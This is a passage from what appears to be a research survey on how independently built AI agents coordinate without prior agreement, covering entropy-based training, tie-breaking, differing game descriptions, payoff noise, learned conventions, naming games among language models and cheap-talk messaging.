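In one example, two agents get 2 if they match on the first or second action and −2 if one picks the first and the other the second. If either picks the third action, they get 1. With a small bonus, each training run settles on the first or second action, and agents from different runs often clash. Once the bonus exceeds a threshold, the risk of a clash outweighs the higher payoff, and agents from every run favour the third action. After training, the developer removes the remaining randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

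Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this type has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same strategy from any starting point, and this strategy respects all the game's symmetries without anyone having to specify them. The theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for each situation and perfectly smooth learning. An earlier version also covered the discrete, noisy learning steps that real programs take, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state that result only as a conjecture.

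In two-player Hanabi, a standard algorithm with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.05, it scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. The previous best cross-play result was 24.30. With five players, the cross-play score rose even more, from 0.32 to 23.59, with a larger coefficient and a different network design. Each result comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences are far larger than the reported errors.

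Agents trained with high entropy still need a tie-breaking function. Forkel and colleagues give an example in which matching on either of two actions pays 3, matching on a third pays 2, and any mismatch pays nothing. Their method chooses at random between the first two actions and averages 1.5, although the agents could get 2 by both choosing the third. The same problem occurs in the lever game. When an agent's partner is almost equally likely to pull any lever, each of the nine better levers is worth slightly more than the tenth, so training favours those nine. The agents then average 1/9, compared with 0.9 for other-play.

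The two-lever game is no easier. If both agents pull levers at random in both rounds, neither "repeat" nor "switch" has an advantage, so training does not push the agents away from random play. Above the threshold, training has only one possible end point, so all developers end up with compatible agents. However, these agents earn 0, while agents with a shared tie-breaking function earn 0.5.

Tie-breaking is slow in large games because it requires many training runs. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 40 hours on a graphics processor for a single run of two-player Hanabi. At that rate, training 32 strategies per developer would take over 1,280 hours, and Hanabi may well have far more than four incompatible types of good strategy. None of the experiments described here tested the tie-breaking network on a game that large.

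### Partners with different programs

Most of these results come from agents whose training differs only in the random seed, although separately built agents will differ in much more. Hu and colleagues tested several network designs. With basic other-play, the simplest design gave almost perfect cross-play, but scores fell as the networks became more complicated. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) evaluates how robust zero-shot coordination methods are to implementation details. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cross-play from a harder test in which the partners come from different algorithms.

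Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different entropy coefficients were almost perfectly compatible if the coefficients were high and close to each other. "Use a large entropy bonus" is also the kind of high-level idea that Treutlein and colleagues would allow developers to share. But networks without memory needed much higher coefficients than networks with memory, so developers who agree only on the idea could still choose settings that don't work together.

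*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends other-play to games in which the agents' payoffs differ. Each agent maximises its own expected payoff while random symmetries shuffle every agent's strategy. In the simulation, agents guess between two options, and the shuffling stops them from preferring one unless their own observations give them a reason.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly try to suppress arbitrary conventions. Its method instead lets agents coordinate through shared attention during the game, a signal that can still help when there is no symmetry left to exploit. This could break ties without a seed, but only in games where agents can observe such a signal before they have to commit.

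## The same game described in two ways

A selection rule always returns the same equilibrium for the same game, but its input is a description written by a developer or an agent. Two agents in the same situation can work from different descriptions, apply the same rule correctly, and still fail to coordinate.

Differences in naming are harmless if the selection rule gives equivalent answers for isomorphic games, which are games that differ only in names. Treutlein and colleagues give an example with two levers in which one developer swaps the numbers of the second agent's levers. The agents then earn a reward for choosing different numbers instead of the same number, but such a rule handles both versions. This requirement doesn't help if the descriptions also differ in how they divide up the moves, how exact the payoffs are, or which options they include.

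### Ten levers pulled twice

Treutlein and colleagues compare two descriptions of a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers, see each other's choice, and then pull again. In each round, the agents get 1 if their levers match and −1 if they don't.

In the sequential description, each player acts twice, and lever 4 in the second round is the same action as lever 4 in the first. Any relabelling applies to both rounds. At the start nothing distinguishes the levers, so the agents choose at random and match one time in ten, for an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. After a match, one lever stands out because both agents have just pulled it, and they pull it again for a certain payoff of 1. After a mismatch, two levers stand out, but nothing distinguishes the agents from each other. Each therefore picks one of those two levers at random. They match half the time, for an expected payoff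 of 0. The total is

−0.8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.7.

Other-play finds this strategy, but the Harsanyi–Selten rule does not, because it works on the standard form. In this game, that form splits each player into 101 decision-makers, one for the first round and one for each of the 100 combinations of levers the agents may have pulled.

Suppose both agents pulled lever 4. The two decision-makers who now move have ten levers of their own. The second-round payoff depends only on whether their choices match, so reordering the levers in the same way for both changes no payoff. Their lever 4 is therefore interchangeable with the other nine. The first round determined who moves second, but it did not single out any of their levers. A rule that respects this symmetry makes them choose at random again, so the expected payoff is −0.8 in each round and −1.6 in total.

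Applying the rule step by step gives the same result. The two decision-makers form a cell with ten equally good levers, and in such a game the rule selects the mixed strategy that plays each lever with equal probability.

Treutlein and colleagues present this comparison informally, and say it is unclear how to apply the rule directly to sequential models of the kind used in machine learning. But the symmetry requirement causes the loss, so any rule that respects all the symmetries of the standard form causes the same loss.

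If one developer uses the sequential description and the other the standard form, their agents also average −1.6. The first agent's better strategy gains nothing, because a partner that picks one of the ten levers at random matches any choice only one time in ten.

A sequential description can also lose the link between the rounds. If a developer numbers the levers 1 to 10 in the first round and 11 to 20 in the second, nothing in the description shows that levers 4 and 14 are the same object. The payoffs don't depend on whether they are the same, so the developer could easily leave that information out.

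The standard form also prevents agents from using messages whose meaning they learn during play. Suppose one agent sends "ba" and then pulls lever 4. If it sends "ba" again before the next round, its partner could reasonably expect lever 4. But in the standard form, the decision-makers who move after the second "ba" have ten interchangeable levers of their own, and earlier uses of the word do not single out any of them. Treutlein and colleagues note that players who respect these symmetries can never learn what each other's messages mean.

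### Which symmetries count

The standard form has too many symmetries for the ten-lever game. Other-play has too few for the two-lever game, so "repeat" and "switch" both remain as solutions even though they are incompatible. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether a "Goldilocks" concept of symmetry exists that would make tie-breaking unnecessary and still allow as much coordination as possible.

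Symmetry has several definitions in the literature, even for one-round games. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate two of them with matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. The game is not symmetric under a definition from von Neumann and Morgenstern, because swapping the players changes who wins. It is symmetric under Nash's definition, which lets a relabelling swap the players and also swap heads and tails for one of them.

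The definition of symmetry can affect what players should do. In *Hidden symmetries and focal points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2013) find that an influential definition by Crawford and Haller, which compares strategies two at a time, is enough for many simple matching games but not for all games. They also find that a definition covering the whole game at once leads to different predictions. Developers who agree to "respect the game's symmetries" would therefore have to specify which definition they mean.

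### Three good colours and a red one

Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a colour. Each player gets 12 if both choose yellow, both choose blue or both choose green, 10 if both choose red, and nothing if their choices differ. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, and if both players choose among them at random, each has an expected payoff of 4. Players who respect the symmetry therefore do best by choosing red.

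This answer depends on how long the game lasts. If the players meet repeatedly, they can start by choosing at random among the three better colours. After a match they repeat it, and after a mismatch each switches to the other's last colour with probability 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the average payoff approaches 12 per round. The expected payoffs in the first four rounds are 4, 8, 10 and 11. The strategy overtakes choosing red every time in the eighth round, when its expected total is slightly more than 80, compared with 80 for red. After seven rounds it is still behind, with about 68 to red's 70.

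Suppose both agents choose between these two strategies according to the number of rounds they expect. If one expects seven rounds and the other expects eight, the first opens with red and the second opens with another colour. They get 0 in the first round because their developers made slightly different guesses about when the game would end.

Small differences in the payoffs are even more awkward. Suppose matching on yellow gives each agent 11.9, matching on blue gives 12 and matching on green gives 12.1. The three colours are no longer interchangeable, and both other-play and payoff dominance now select green, the unique best choice. If the agents know the exact payoffs, this is an improvement, because each gets 12.1 instead of 10.

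But agents often have to estimate payoffs. If one agent's estimates are exact, it chooses green. If the other agent estimates 12 for yellow, 12.1 for blue and 12.05 for green, it chooses blue. Both agents then get 0, even though none of the estimates is wrong by more than 1 per cent. If the errors are much larger than the differences between the colours, the agents effectively choose at random, and their expected payoff falls back to about 4.

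Suppose each agent independently identifies green as the best colour with probability q and otherwise chooses blue. Their expected payoff is 12.1q² + 12(1 − q)², which exceeds the 10 they would get from red only if q is above about 0.904. If the errors in the agents' payoff estimates are independent and normally distributed, reaching that probability requires a standard deviation of about 0.05 or less, which is under half a per cent of the payoff.

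Van Damme's *Equilibrium selection in team games* (1996) uses this kind of uncertainty to argue for red. As Tewolde and colleagues summarise the argument, even the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason for both players to choose red, whether the payoffs vary at random or each player has private information about them. An agent that sees green as best must also consider what its partner sees, whereas red is easy to identify because its payoff is far from the others.

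The calculation above suggests that "slightest" is too strong for these payoffs, because sufficiently accurate agents do better with green. Red is also safe only if both agents choose it, since an agent that plays red gets nothing against a partner that follows its own estimates. Still, red is a sensible choice for a protocol if payoff estimates are rough, and the developers could write it into the standard. Tewolde and colleagues leave a general theory of approximate symmetries to future work.

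### How tiny errors change the stag hunt

Errors matter in the colour game because they are large compared with the differences between the colours, but in the stag hunt errors of any size can change the answer.

In one version of the game, Stag yields 1 if both agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always yields x. If x is exactly 0.7, the 1988 rule selects Stag by payoff dominance. In another description of the game, x could have been anything from below 0 to above 1, and each agent sees it with a small error and knows that its partner does too.

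An agent that sees a value above 1 plays Hare whatever it expects from its partner. An agent that sees a value just below 1 thinks its partner is about equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower one. It therefore expects its partner to play Hare at least about half the time. That makes Stag worth at most about 1/2, so the agent also plays Hare. This lowers the value at which agents switch to Hare, and repeating the reasoning lowers it further until it reaches 1/2. Stag is always better at values below 0, and a parallel argument extends its range up to 1/2. At 0.7, both agents therefore play Hare.

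*Global games and equilibrium selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) developed this approach, which selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. Two developers could therefore agree on the payoffs to many decimal places and still get different answers. Suppose one enters x = 0.7 as an exact number and applies the 1988 rule, while the other includes the tiny measurement error in its description of the game and follows the 1993 approach. The first developer's agent plays Stag and gets 0, while the second's plays Hare and gets 0.7.

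### Training agents on different versions of a game

Most research on zero-shot coordination assumes that both developers have the same description of the game and know that they do. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its example is an earthquake zone where robots from several manufacturers have different sensors and interpret their surroundings differently.

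In their model, the true game is first drawn at random. Each agent then sees its own distorted version of it, but the agents' actions and rewards come from the true game. The agents share knowledge of the probabilities of the possible games and of how each agent's version is distorted.

Anwar and colleagues show that this amounts to one larger game that all agents know. The true game becomes a hidden part of the larger game's state, and each agent's version becomes a private observation. A strategy specifies what to do for each version the agent might see. Developers can train agents on the larger game with existing methods, including other-play.

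The same construction would let agents with different descriptions use a universal selection rule, since they could all apply it to the larger game. But the number of possible plans would be enormous. With three levers and ten possible payoff values for each, an agent could see 1,000 versions. A complete plan names one lever for each version, so there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ plans, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁷.

Anwar and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated environments:

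- In a one-round game with three levers, each lever's true reward comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Each agent sees the rewards with added noise, and a mismatch costs 2.
- A longer version has 16 rounds, and agents see which lever their partner pulled in the previous round.
- On a grid with four mines, both agents must reach the same mine to earn its reward. They don't know how fast their partner moves, and slow agents may not have time to look for the better mines.
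- In another grid, a barrier separates the agents, and they must stand on corresponding squares and guess each other's secret token. Squares farther from the barrier usually pay more, but an agent that goes too far may lose sight of its partner's token.

In the one-round game without noise, both agents pull the best lever and earn about 6.7 on average. If there is so much noise that they effectively choose at random, their average falls to 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 2, or about 0.33.

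Self-play agents generally coordinated poorly with agents from other training runs in all four environments. Agents trained on noisy versions did much better, but only if their partner's noise matched the noise they had trained with. When one agent had more accurate information than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information.

Anwar and colleagues then varied the type or amount of noise during training. In the 16-round lever game, this let a pair use the better-informed agent's knowledge, because the other agent could learn from its partner's choices. When one agent saw the exact rewards and the other saw them with noise of standard deviation 5, the pair did about as well as two agents that both saw the exact rewards. In the one-round game, the agents had no chance to learn from each other's choices, and this training made little difference.

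The agents also continued to coordinate well in the 16-round game when they had only a rough idea of how noisy their partner's information was. But the benefits largely disappeared if only one of the two agents had trained with varied noise, so a developer can't solve the problem unless other developers prepare their agents in a similar way. Performance fell as the number of agents rose to five, particularly with noise.

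Anwar and colleagues call their investigation quite preliminary, and their environments are small. Their approach also requires some common knowledge, since the agents have to know the range of possible games and at least roughly how their partners' information might be wrong. This is less demanding than requiring identical descriptions, but a robot in an earthquake zone might not meet this requirement either.

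The noisy setting seems to have no direct follow-up, but *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies agents that have even less in common. A sender and a receiver act in separate environments, and the only things they both observe are the signal and the reward. Neither knows in advance which actions earn a reward. The experiment measures how well they coordinate and, separately, whether they interpret the signals the same way, because they can coordinate even when their interpretations differ.

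### What a standard would have to fix

A standard would have to define a canonical form, one agreed way of writing down each game. For the ten-lever game, it would have to say whether the two rounds belong to one game, whether actions keep their identity between rounds, and which relabellings count as symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues' label-free coordination game already assumes part of this. Each developer's labels are random, but all developers number the states, actions and observations from 1 upwards and use the same type of mathematical model. Anwar and colleagues go further and argue that the usual training setup requires developers to share their simulator's code or agree on its details, which is hard for those who do not know each other.

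A canonical form that also removes differences in labelling can be slow to compute. A program that puts any game into such a form can test whether two games are isomorphic by comparing the results, so computing the form is at least as hard as graph isomorphism.

The units of the payoffs can also affect which equilibrium is selected. In the earlier example, Dong and Zhang's procedure selected A, which gave the agents 16 and 1, over B, which gave them 5 each. If the first developer switches to a unit four times as large, the payoffs become 4 and 1 for A, and 1.25 and 5 for B. The sums of the square roots are now 3 for A and about 3.35 for B, so the procedure selects B. The Harsanyi–Selten rule compares products in this game, so it selects B in either unit.

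Rounding the payoffs corrects some small errors but not all. If both agents round to whole numbers, 11.9, 12 and 12.1 all become 12, the symmetry returns, and both choose red. But two agents can round the same payoff differently if its true value is close to a boundary such as 11.5. With errors of up to 0.1, this can happen to one payoff in five if the payoffs are evenly spread. In a table with 16 payoffs, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is close enough to a boundary to be rounded differently. Some of these differences would change the selected equilibrium, though many would not.

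Coarser rounding makes these disagreements rarer but discards useful information. If both agents round to the nearest 10, all four colours appear to have a payoff of 10. Red no longer stands out, so the agents choose among the four colours at random, for an expected payoff of about 2.9.

The standard must also specify which options to include. An agent that sees all four colours in the original game chooses red, but a partner that sees only yellow and red chooses yellow, because it is then the unique best option, and they fail to match. Removing dominated actions can also change the result. *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories* (van Damme, 1990) shows that some games have only one equilibrium left after repeated deletion of dominated actions, but the Harsanyi–Selten rule selects a different equilibrium when applied to the full game. A developer who removes those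 actions to save computing time would therefore get a different answer from one who leaves them in.

Developers can settle all this for a closed task such as Hanabi, whose rulebook fixes the cards, moves and score. A regulator could do something similar for vehicles at a junction by publishing a short list of manoeuvres and a coarse payoff table. The table would miss details that matter to particular vehicles, but the vehicles would all be playing the same game.

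An open-ended task, such as searching a collapsed building or repairing a large program, has no such list. Each agent has to decide for itself what its options are, what they are worth and when the task ends. A standard could require all agents to use the same modelling software, but they would still give it different sensor readings or documents. If a language model writes the description or makes the choice, the wording can also affect the result. In the signalling game from Hayler and colleagues, GPT models chose the safe option more often when the signals were a red light and a blue light.

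Agents could compare their descriptions before they act, but this requires communication. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns that exchanging point estimates is not enough to reconcile agents with different beliefs, because the exchange must also be common knowledge. For open-ended tasks, it would probably be more reliable for one agent or a shared server to write the description and send it to everyone, with each agent confirming that it will use that version.

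## Conventions learned from data or repeated play

Agents can also coordinate without a prior agreement if they can observe behaviour. An agent that joins an established group can learn the group's convention from records of what its members do. Agents that meet repeatedly can form a convention as they play, but they need time to make mistakes.

### Learning a convention that others already follow

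*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studies an agent that trains in a simulator and then joins a group that already plays some equilibrium. The agent doesn't know which equilibrium, but it has a small set of observations of what group members did in particular situations.

The agent would usually need both the simulator and the observations. With self-play alone, it learns to drive well but may do so on the wrong side of the road, while imitation teaches it the correct side but a few records cover only a few of the situations it will meet. Together they can be enough because most ways of behaving are not equilibria. If driving on the left and driving on the right are the only two stable patterns, the agent can tell from a handful of observations which one is in use.

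In a small game, the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the observations most likely. This takes too long in larger games, so Lerer and Peysakhovich add the observations to the training objective. Each simulated agent adjusts its strategy π to maximise

expected reward + λ × (sum of log π(a | s) over the observations).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, so the second part grows as the strategy comes closer to what the group did. The weight λ is 1 in the experiments.

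A few observations can have a large effect because the simulated agents also respond to each other. The more of them drive on the right, the more reason the others have to do the same. The observations only have to push training into the basin of attraction of the group's equilibrium, which is the set of starting points from which learning reaches that equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simple process in which two players take turns switching to a best response. They assume that the process always converges, and that a player who moves closer to a convention never gives the partner a reason to move away from it. Under these assumptions, starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin, and at least one possible observation enlarges it.

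Forcing agents to match the data throughout training can create false equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and get a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one agent must always play A, it becomes stable for the other four to play B. Developers can prevent this by reducing λ to zero during training, although a constant λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

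In the first experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Twenty self-play runs produced two conventions, left-hand and right-hand driving. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to get a new agent to drive on the group's side of the road. Imitating the same data did not produce a good driver.

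In the second experiment, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. Imitation worked for new speakers, who only need to learn which symbol goes with which landmark. It failed badly for listeners, who also have to navigate, but the combined method succeeded with relatively few observations.

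The third is a stag hunt on a grid, where a plant is worth 1 and a stag is worth 5 to each agent if both reach it together. No run of ordinary self-play led to joint hunting, because an agent does worse by hunting while its partner is still learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to train a group of hunters. With a moderate number of observations from this group, new agents often learned to hunt under the original payoffs, and they got higher payoffs than agents trained together by self-play. Agents can therefore learn the better equilibrium from data, without a rule that ranks payoff dominance first, but only if some group already plays it.

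*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) also aims to have agents adopt a specific existing convention. It distinguishes this from work in which designers decide in advance what people will prefer and build in that behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave open what happens when agents' interests partly conflict.

### Predicting what people will choose

An agent may have no records of how its partner's group chose in the same situation, but it may have records of how other people chose in similar ones. Zuckerman and colleagues used such records to train agents to predict human focal points. Agents that learned from raw descriptions of the games were right only about 5 to 10 per cent more often than a random guess. Agents that first scored each option by the four focal-point rules, and then learned how much each score mattered, made 40 to 80 per cent more correct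 predictions than the raw-data agents. Scoring the options first also cut the training time from four hours to three minutes in the game with piles of money.

The learned scores were still useful when the game moved to a board of a different shape, with textures instead of colours. The agent with learned scores was right about 62 per cent of the time, while the raw-data agent did no better than random guessing among the three piles.

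The choice people converge on can differ between populations. Schelling asked 41 people to tick the same square of a four-by-four grid, and 24 ticked the upper-left corner. When Zuckerman and colleagues repeated this with 81 students who write from right to left, 40 chose the upper-left corner and 32 the upper-right. Two agents could therefore each predict their own population well and still fail to coordinate with each other. Wording also affected the choice, with 23 of 30 people choosing heads when asked "Heads or tails?", compared with 13 of 29 when asked "Tails or heads?".

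### Forming a convention by playing

Agents without any records can create their own history through repeated play. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out optimal strategies for repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. Players without common labels choose at random until they match, then use the match as a precedent, which serves as a focal point for later rounds. Early on, they sometimes take an action that is worse in the current round because it may produce a useful precedent.

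In the repeated colour game from Tewolde and colleagues, players can mismatch several times before they coordinate. They first choose at random among the three colours that pay 12, ignoring red, which pays 10. After a mismatch, each player keeps its colour or copies the other's with equal probability.

Suppose one player chose yellow and the other blue. If both keep their colours, they miss again, and if both copy, they swap colours and also miss. They match if one keeps and the other copies, which happens half the time. The same is true after every further mismatch, so players who miss in the first round need two more rounds on average. The expected number of rounds up to the first match is

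1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (1 + 2) = 7/3, or about 2.3.

Each player therefore loses 4/3 rounds' worth of payoff on average, or 16 points. The average payoff per round over T rounds is about 12 − 16/T, which is 10.4 for ten rounds and 11.84 for a hundred.

With exactly three interchangeable options, players can coordinate faster by using Haller and Crawford's solution, described in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996). After a mismatch, both players move to the unused option, as in Muglich and colleagues' three-lever game. This takes 5/3 rounds on average. Keeping or copying is slower but works with any number of options. With ten equally good levers, it takes 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 rounds on average, compared with ten if the players choose at random every time.

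The two rules also work together. If one player keeps or copies while the other moves to the unused colour and stays there, a mismatch in the first round makes another certain in the second. From the third round on, the first player copies the second with probability 1/2 in each round. The average wait is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4 = 3 rounds. Developers who choose different learning rules can therefore lose very little, whereas agents with different fixed rules may never match.

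Trying for a match makes sense only if enough rounds remain to make up for the losses from failed attempts. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) includes the state of the coordination mechanism in the agents' planning problem, so they can weigh the long-term losses from miscoordination and avoid some coordination problems altogether. For players who keep or copy in the colour game, the state is whether they have matched yet. If they have just failed to match, they should try again with six or more rounds left and switch to red with four or fewer. With five left, both choices have an expected total of 50.

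### Agreeing on how to learn

Goyal and Janssen object that such methods already assume a convention. With two actions, players who have matched must still choose between repeating and alternating. Other-play cannot resolve this same ambiguity in the two-lever game. More observations don't remove it, because any finite record of play is consistent with many plans for the future. With three actions the best plan is unique, but they find the same difficulty with four actions and with six or more.

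Even agents that agree to repeat a successful action can disagree about what counts as repeating it. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in which one player's word for an action refers to the other action after a certain time. A practical version would be two robots that both choose a red box on the left before somebody swaps the boxes. If one robot then repeats "red" and the other repeats "left", they choose different boxes.

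Players could also assign probabilities to their partner's possible plans and update them after each round. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this leads to an equilibrium of the repeated game if the players' initial beliefs do not exclude what happens. Suppose the partner always plays R. A player who gives this plan some probability at the start becomes almost certain of it. But a player who considers only plans that switch from R to L at some point may expect the switch to come each round, play L, and never match. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the right initial beliefs are a kind of convention.

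People don't always find the best learning rule either. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found evidence of optimal learning only when the task required little mental effort and the players had little information. Some players failed to use the optimal strategy even when only one strategy was optimal.

The objection is right that some shared background is necessary, but a developer needs much less of it to implement a one-sentence rule such as "keep or copy until you match, then repeat" than to implement a complete selection rule.

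### Naming games between language models

Language models seem to share part of this background without any instruction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt included its last five interactions, but not the fact that it belonged to a group. All agents in a group ran on the same model, and each saw the letters in a new random order every time.

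With each of the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama), the whole group settled on one letter. Three models did so by population round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. A population round is a unit of time that grows with the size of the group. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then looked at individual choices between the letters Q and M. After a success, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and the other models behaved similarly. Repeating a successful choice is the precedent rule that Goyal and Janssen say rationality alone can't supply.

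After a failure, the agent switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time. That works in a large group, but would be a poor rule for two agents that only meet each other. If one plays Q and the other M, both will probably switch and fail to match again. At these rates they would match in the second round about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each chose at random whether to switch.

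The agents' first choices showed no significant preference for either letter, but their later choices did. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this accumulate as agents interact, so a group can favour one convention even though its members start out neutral. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

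Collective bias acts like an unplanned tie-breaker. It makes two separate groups of the same model more likely to choose the same letter, but the favoured letters vary between models. Testing one agent alone would not reveal which letter its group will favour.

### Overturning a convention

In another experiment, some agents always used the alternative letter, and the rest adopted it if there were enough of these committed agents. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent for a weak convention among Llama 3 agents to 67 per cent for a strong one among Llama 2 agents. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker convention even with no committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25 per cent from experiments with people.

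Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg criticised the study, arguing that consensus is trivial when agents keep the most recent name that worked, and that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that different pairs first succeed with different names, so agents that held on to their first success would prevent a group-wide consensus. On the second point, they report that every model they tested took the prompt to describe a game with one partner, and they add that a memorised outcome would not explain why a minority can overturn it.

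The reply is convincing on the first point, but for a protocol, where the behaviour comes from matters less than whether different models share it. If they have all learned from similar texts to repeat a success, this shared habit helps them coordinate.

Research from 2026 broadly confirms that language models can form conventions, though they don't always do so. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares them with the classical naming game. In that game, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, a speaker picks a word at random from its list. If the hearer knows the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its own list. The classical game took a median of 2,076 interactions to reach consensus, and every language model that converged was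 2 to 28 times faster. In one run, six committed agents in a group of 24 overturned an established convention within 162 interactions.

The group's structure also matters. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents in networks where each deals with three neighbours, and describes some groups that agree and others that fragment. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates larger networks using the choice probabilities of the four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues studied. Their experiments used only one model per group, so they do not test agents from different developers.

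### Learned conventions compared with a fixed rule

A shared fixed rule can prevent the first failure, while agents that form a convention during play usually fail several times before it settles. Losing 16 points in the colour game is acceptable if it leads to hundreds of later matches. Early failures are unacceptable if a mismatch means a collision, or if the agents meet only once.

Learning from records avoids these failures, but only if a convention already exists and the records come from the right group. The first vehicles on a new kind of road have no earlier traffic to observe. If half the observed vehicles drive on the left and half on the right, the records favour neither side. Agents that follow a fixed rule don't need such data, although their developers still need evidence that others use the rule.

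Learned conventions can also change, which is useful when the old convention was bad but gives influence to anyone who controls enough agents. A company that runs a quarter of the agents could impose its preferred convention by refusing to adapt. Agents with a fixed rule would not switch, but they would then fail to coordinate in about a quarter of their meetings if partners are random.

Coordination is hardest when two groups meet after settling on different conventions. Each agent has long succeeded with its own convention, so it will wrongly expect the other group to follow it too. In the traffic experiment, agents that had learned to drive on one side earned less among agents that drove on the other, even though both groups drove well among themselves.

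The groups could exchange records before they meet, since 20 observations were enough for a new driver. But if both groups adapt, they swap sides and still collide, so they need a rule for which group adapts. Among human drivers, visitors drive on the side used in the country they enter. A standard could apply the same rule to agents wherever it is clear which are the visitors.

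## Agreement by message, from cheap talk to aircraft collision avoidance

Agents that can exchange messages before they act don't have to learn each other's conventions, because one of them can announce what it will do. Economists call messages cheap talk if they have no direct effect on payoffs and don't bind the sender. In the lever game, one agent sends "I will pull lever 4", the other pulls lever 4 too, and both get 1. The sender can pick any of the nine good levers by any method, since its partner only has to read the message. The agents therefore don't need a shared rule for choosing levers, but they still need a shared language and a way to decide who speaks.

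The message is useless without a shared language. Two robots that number the levers from opposite ends would still fail to coordinate, just as two language models did when they interpreted the light in opposite ways in Hayler and colleagues' signalling game.

Agents that can exchange messages still need a rule for whose proposal to follow. If both announce a lever at the same moment, each choosing at random among the nine good ones, their announcements will differ eight times out of nine. If each then switches to the other's lever, they still fail to match. The developers could rank the agents by name, or have each agent attach a long random number to its proposal and have both follow the proposal with the higher number. The random number works even for two identical copies of a program. Either rule fits in one sentence and applies to every game, so it is much easier to share than the Harsanyi–Selten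 rule.

### A shared random signal

Agents can also coordinate on a signal that neither sends, as drivers do at a traffic light. Suppose a public server announces a random number from 1 to 9, and both agents pull the lever with that number. Neither gains by ignoring the number while the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which each player has a planned action for every signal it might see, and no player gains by deviating if the others follow their plans. The agents still need a shared rule for translating the signal into an action.

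A signal is especially useful in the game of chicken, where each agent gets −10 if they crash and, if only one gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. Without a signal, a rule that treats the agents alike makes each give way with probability 0.9. They then crash 1 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is −0.1. If a shared coin toss decides who gives way, they never crash and the average is 0. The coin toss needs no outside enforcement, because an agent that refuses to give way when it should gets −10 instead of −1.

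Two agents without a server can toss the coin by message. Each sends 0 or 1 at random. If the numbers match, the agent they agreed on beforehand gives way, and otherwise the other does. But an agent that waits to see its partner's number can choose the result. To prevent this, both agents can first send an encrypted commitment to their number and then reveal the number, which adds a second round of messages.

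### Whether a promise to play Stag means anything

Agents in the lever game have no reason to lie, because an agent that is about to pull lever 7 loses by announcing lever 4. Aumann argued that the stag hunt is different, and his argument changed Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance. A sender wants its partner to play Stag whatever the sender plans to do, so the message "I will play Stag" is no evidence of what it will do. A partner that thought Stag and Hare equally likely before the message should still think so afterwards, and at those odds it should play Hare.

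*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) sets out the opposing case. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message self-committing if a sender who expects to be believed has a reason to carry it out. "I will play Stag" is self-committing because, if the partner believes it and plays Stag, the sender gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it. Farrell also argued that the order of events matters. He finds Aumann's criticism compelling if the sender chooses its move before writing the message, but thinks the matter is less clear if the message comes first, because the sender still has a choice to make when it considers how the partner will react.

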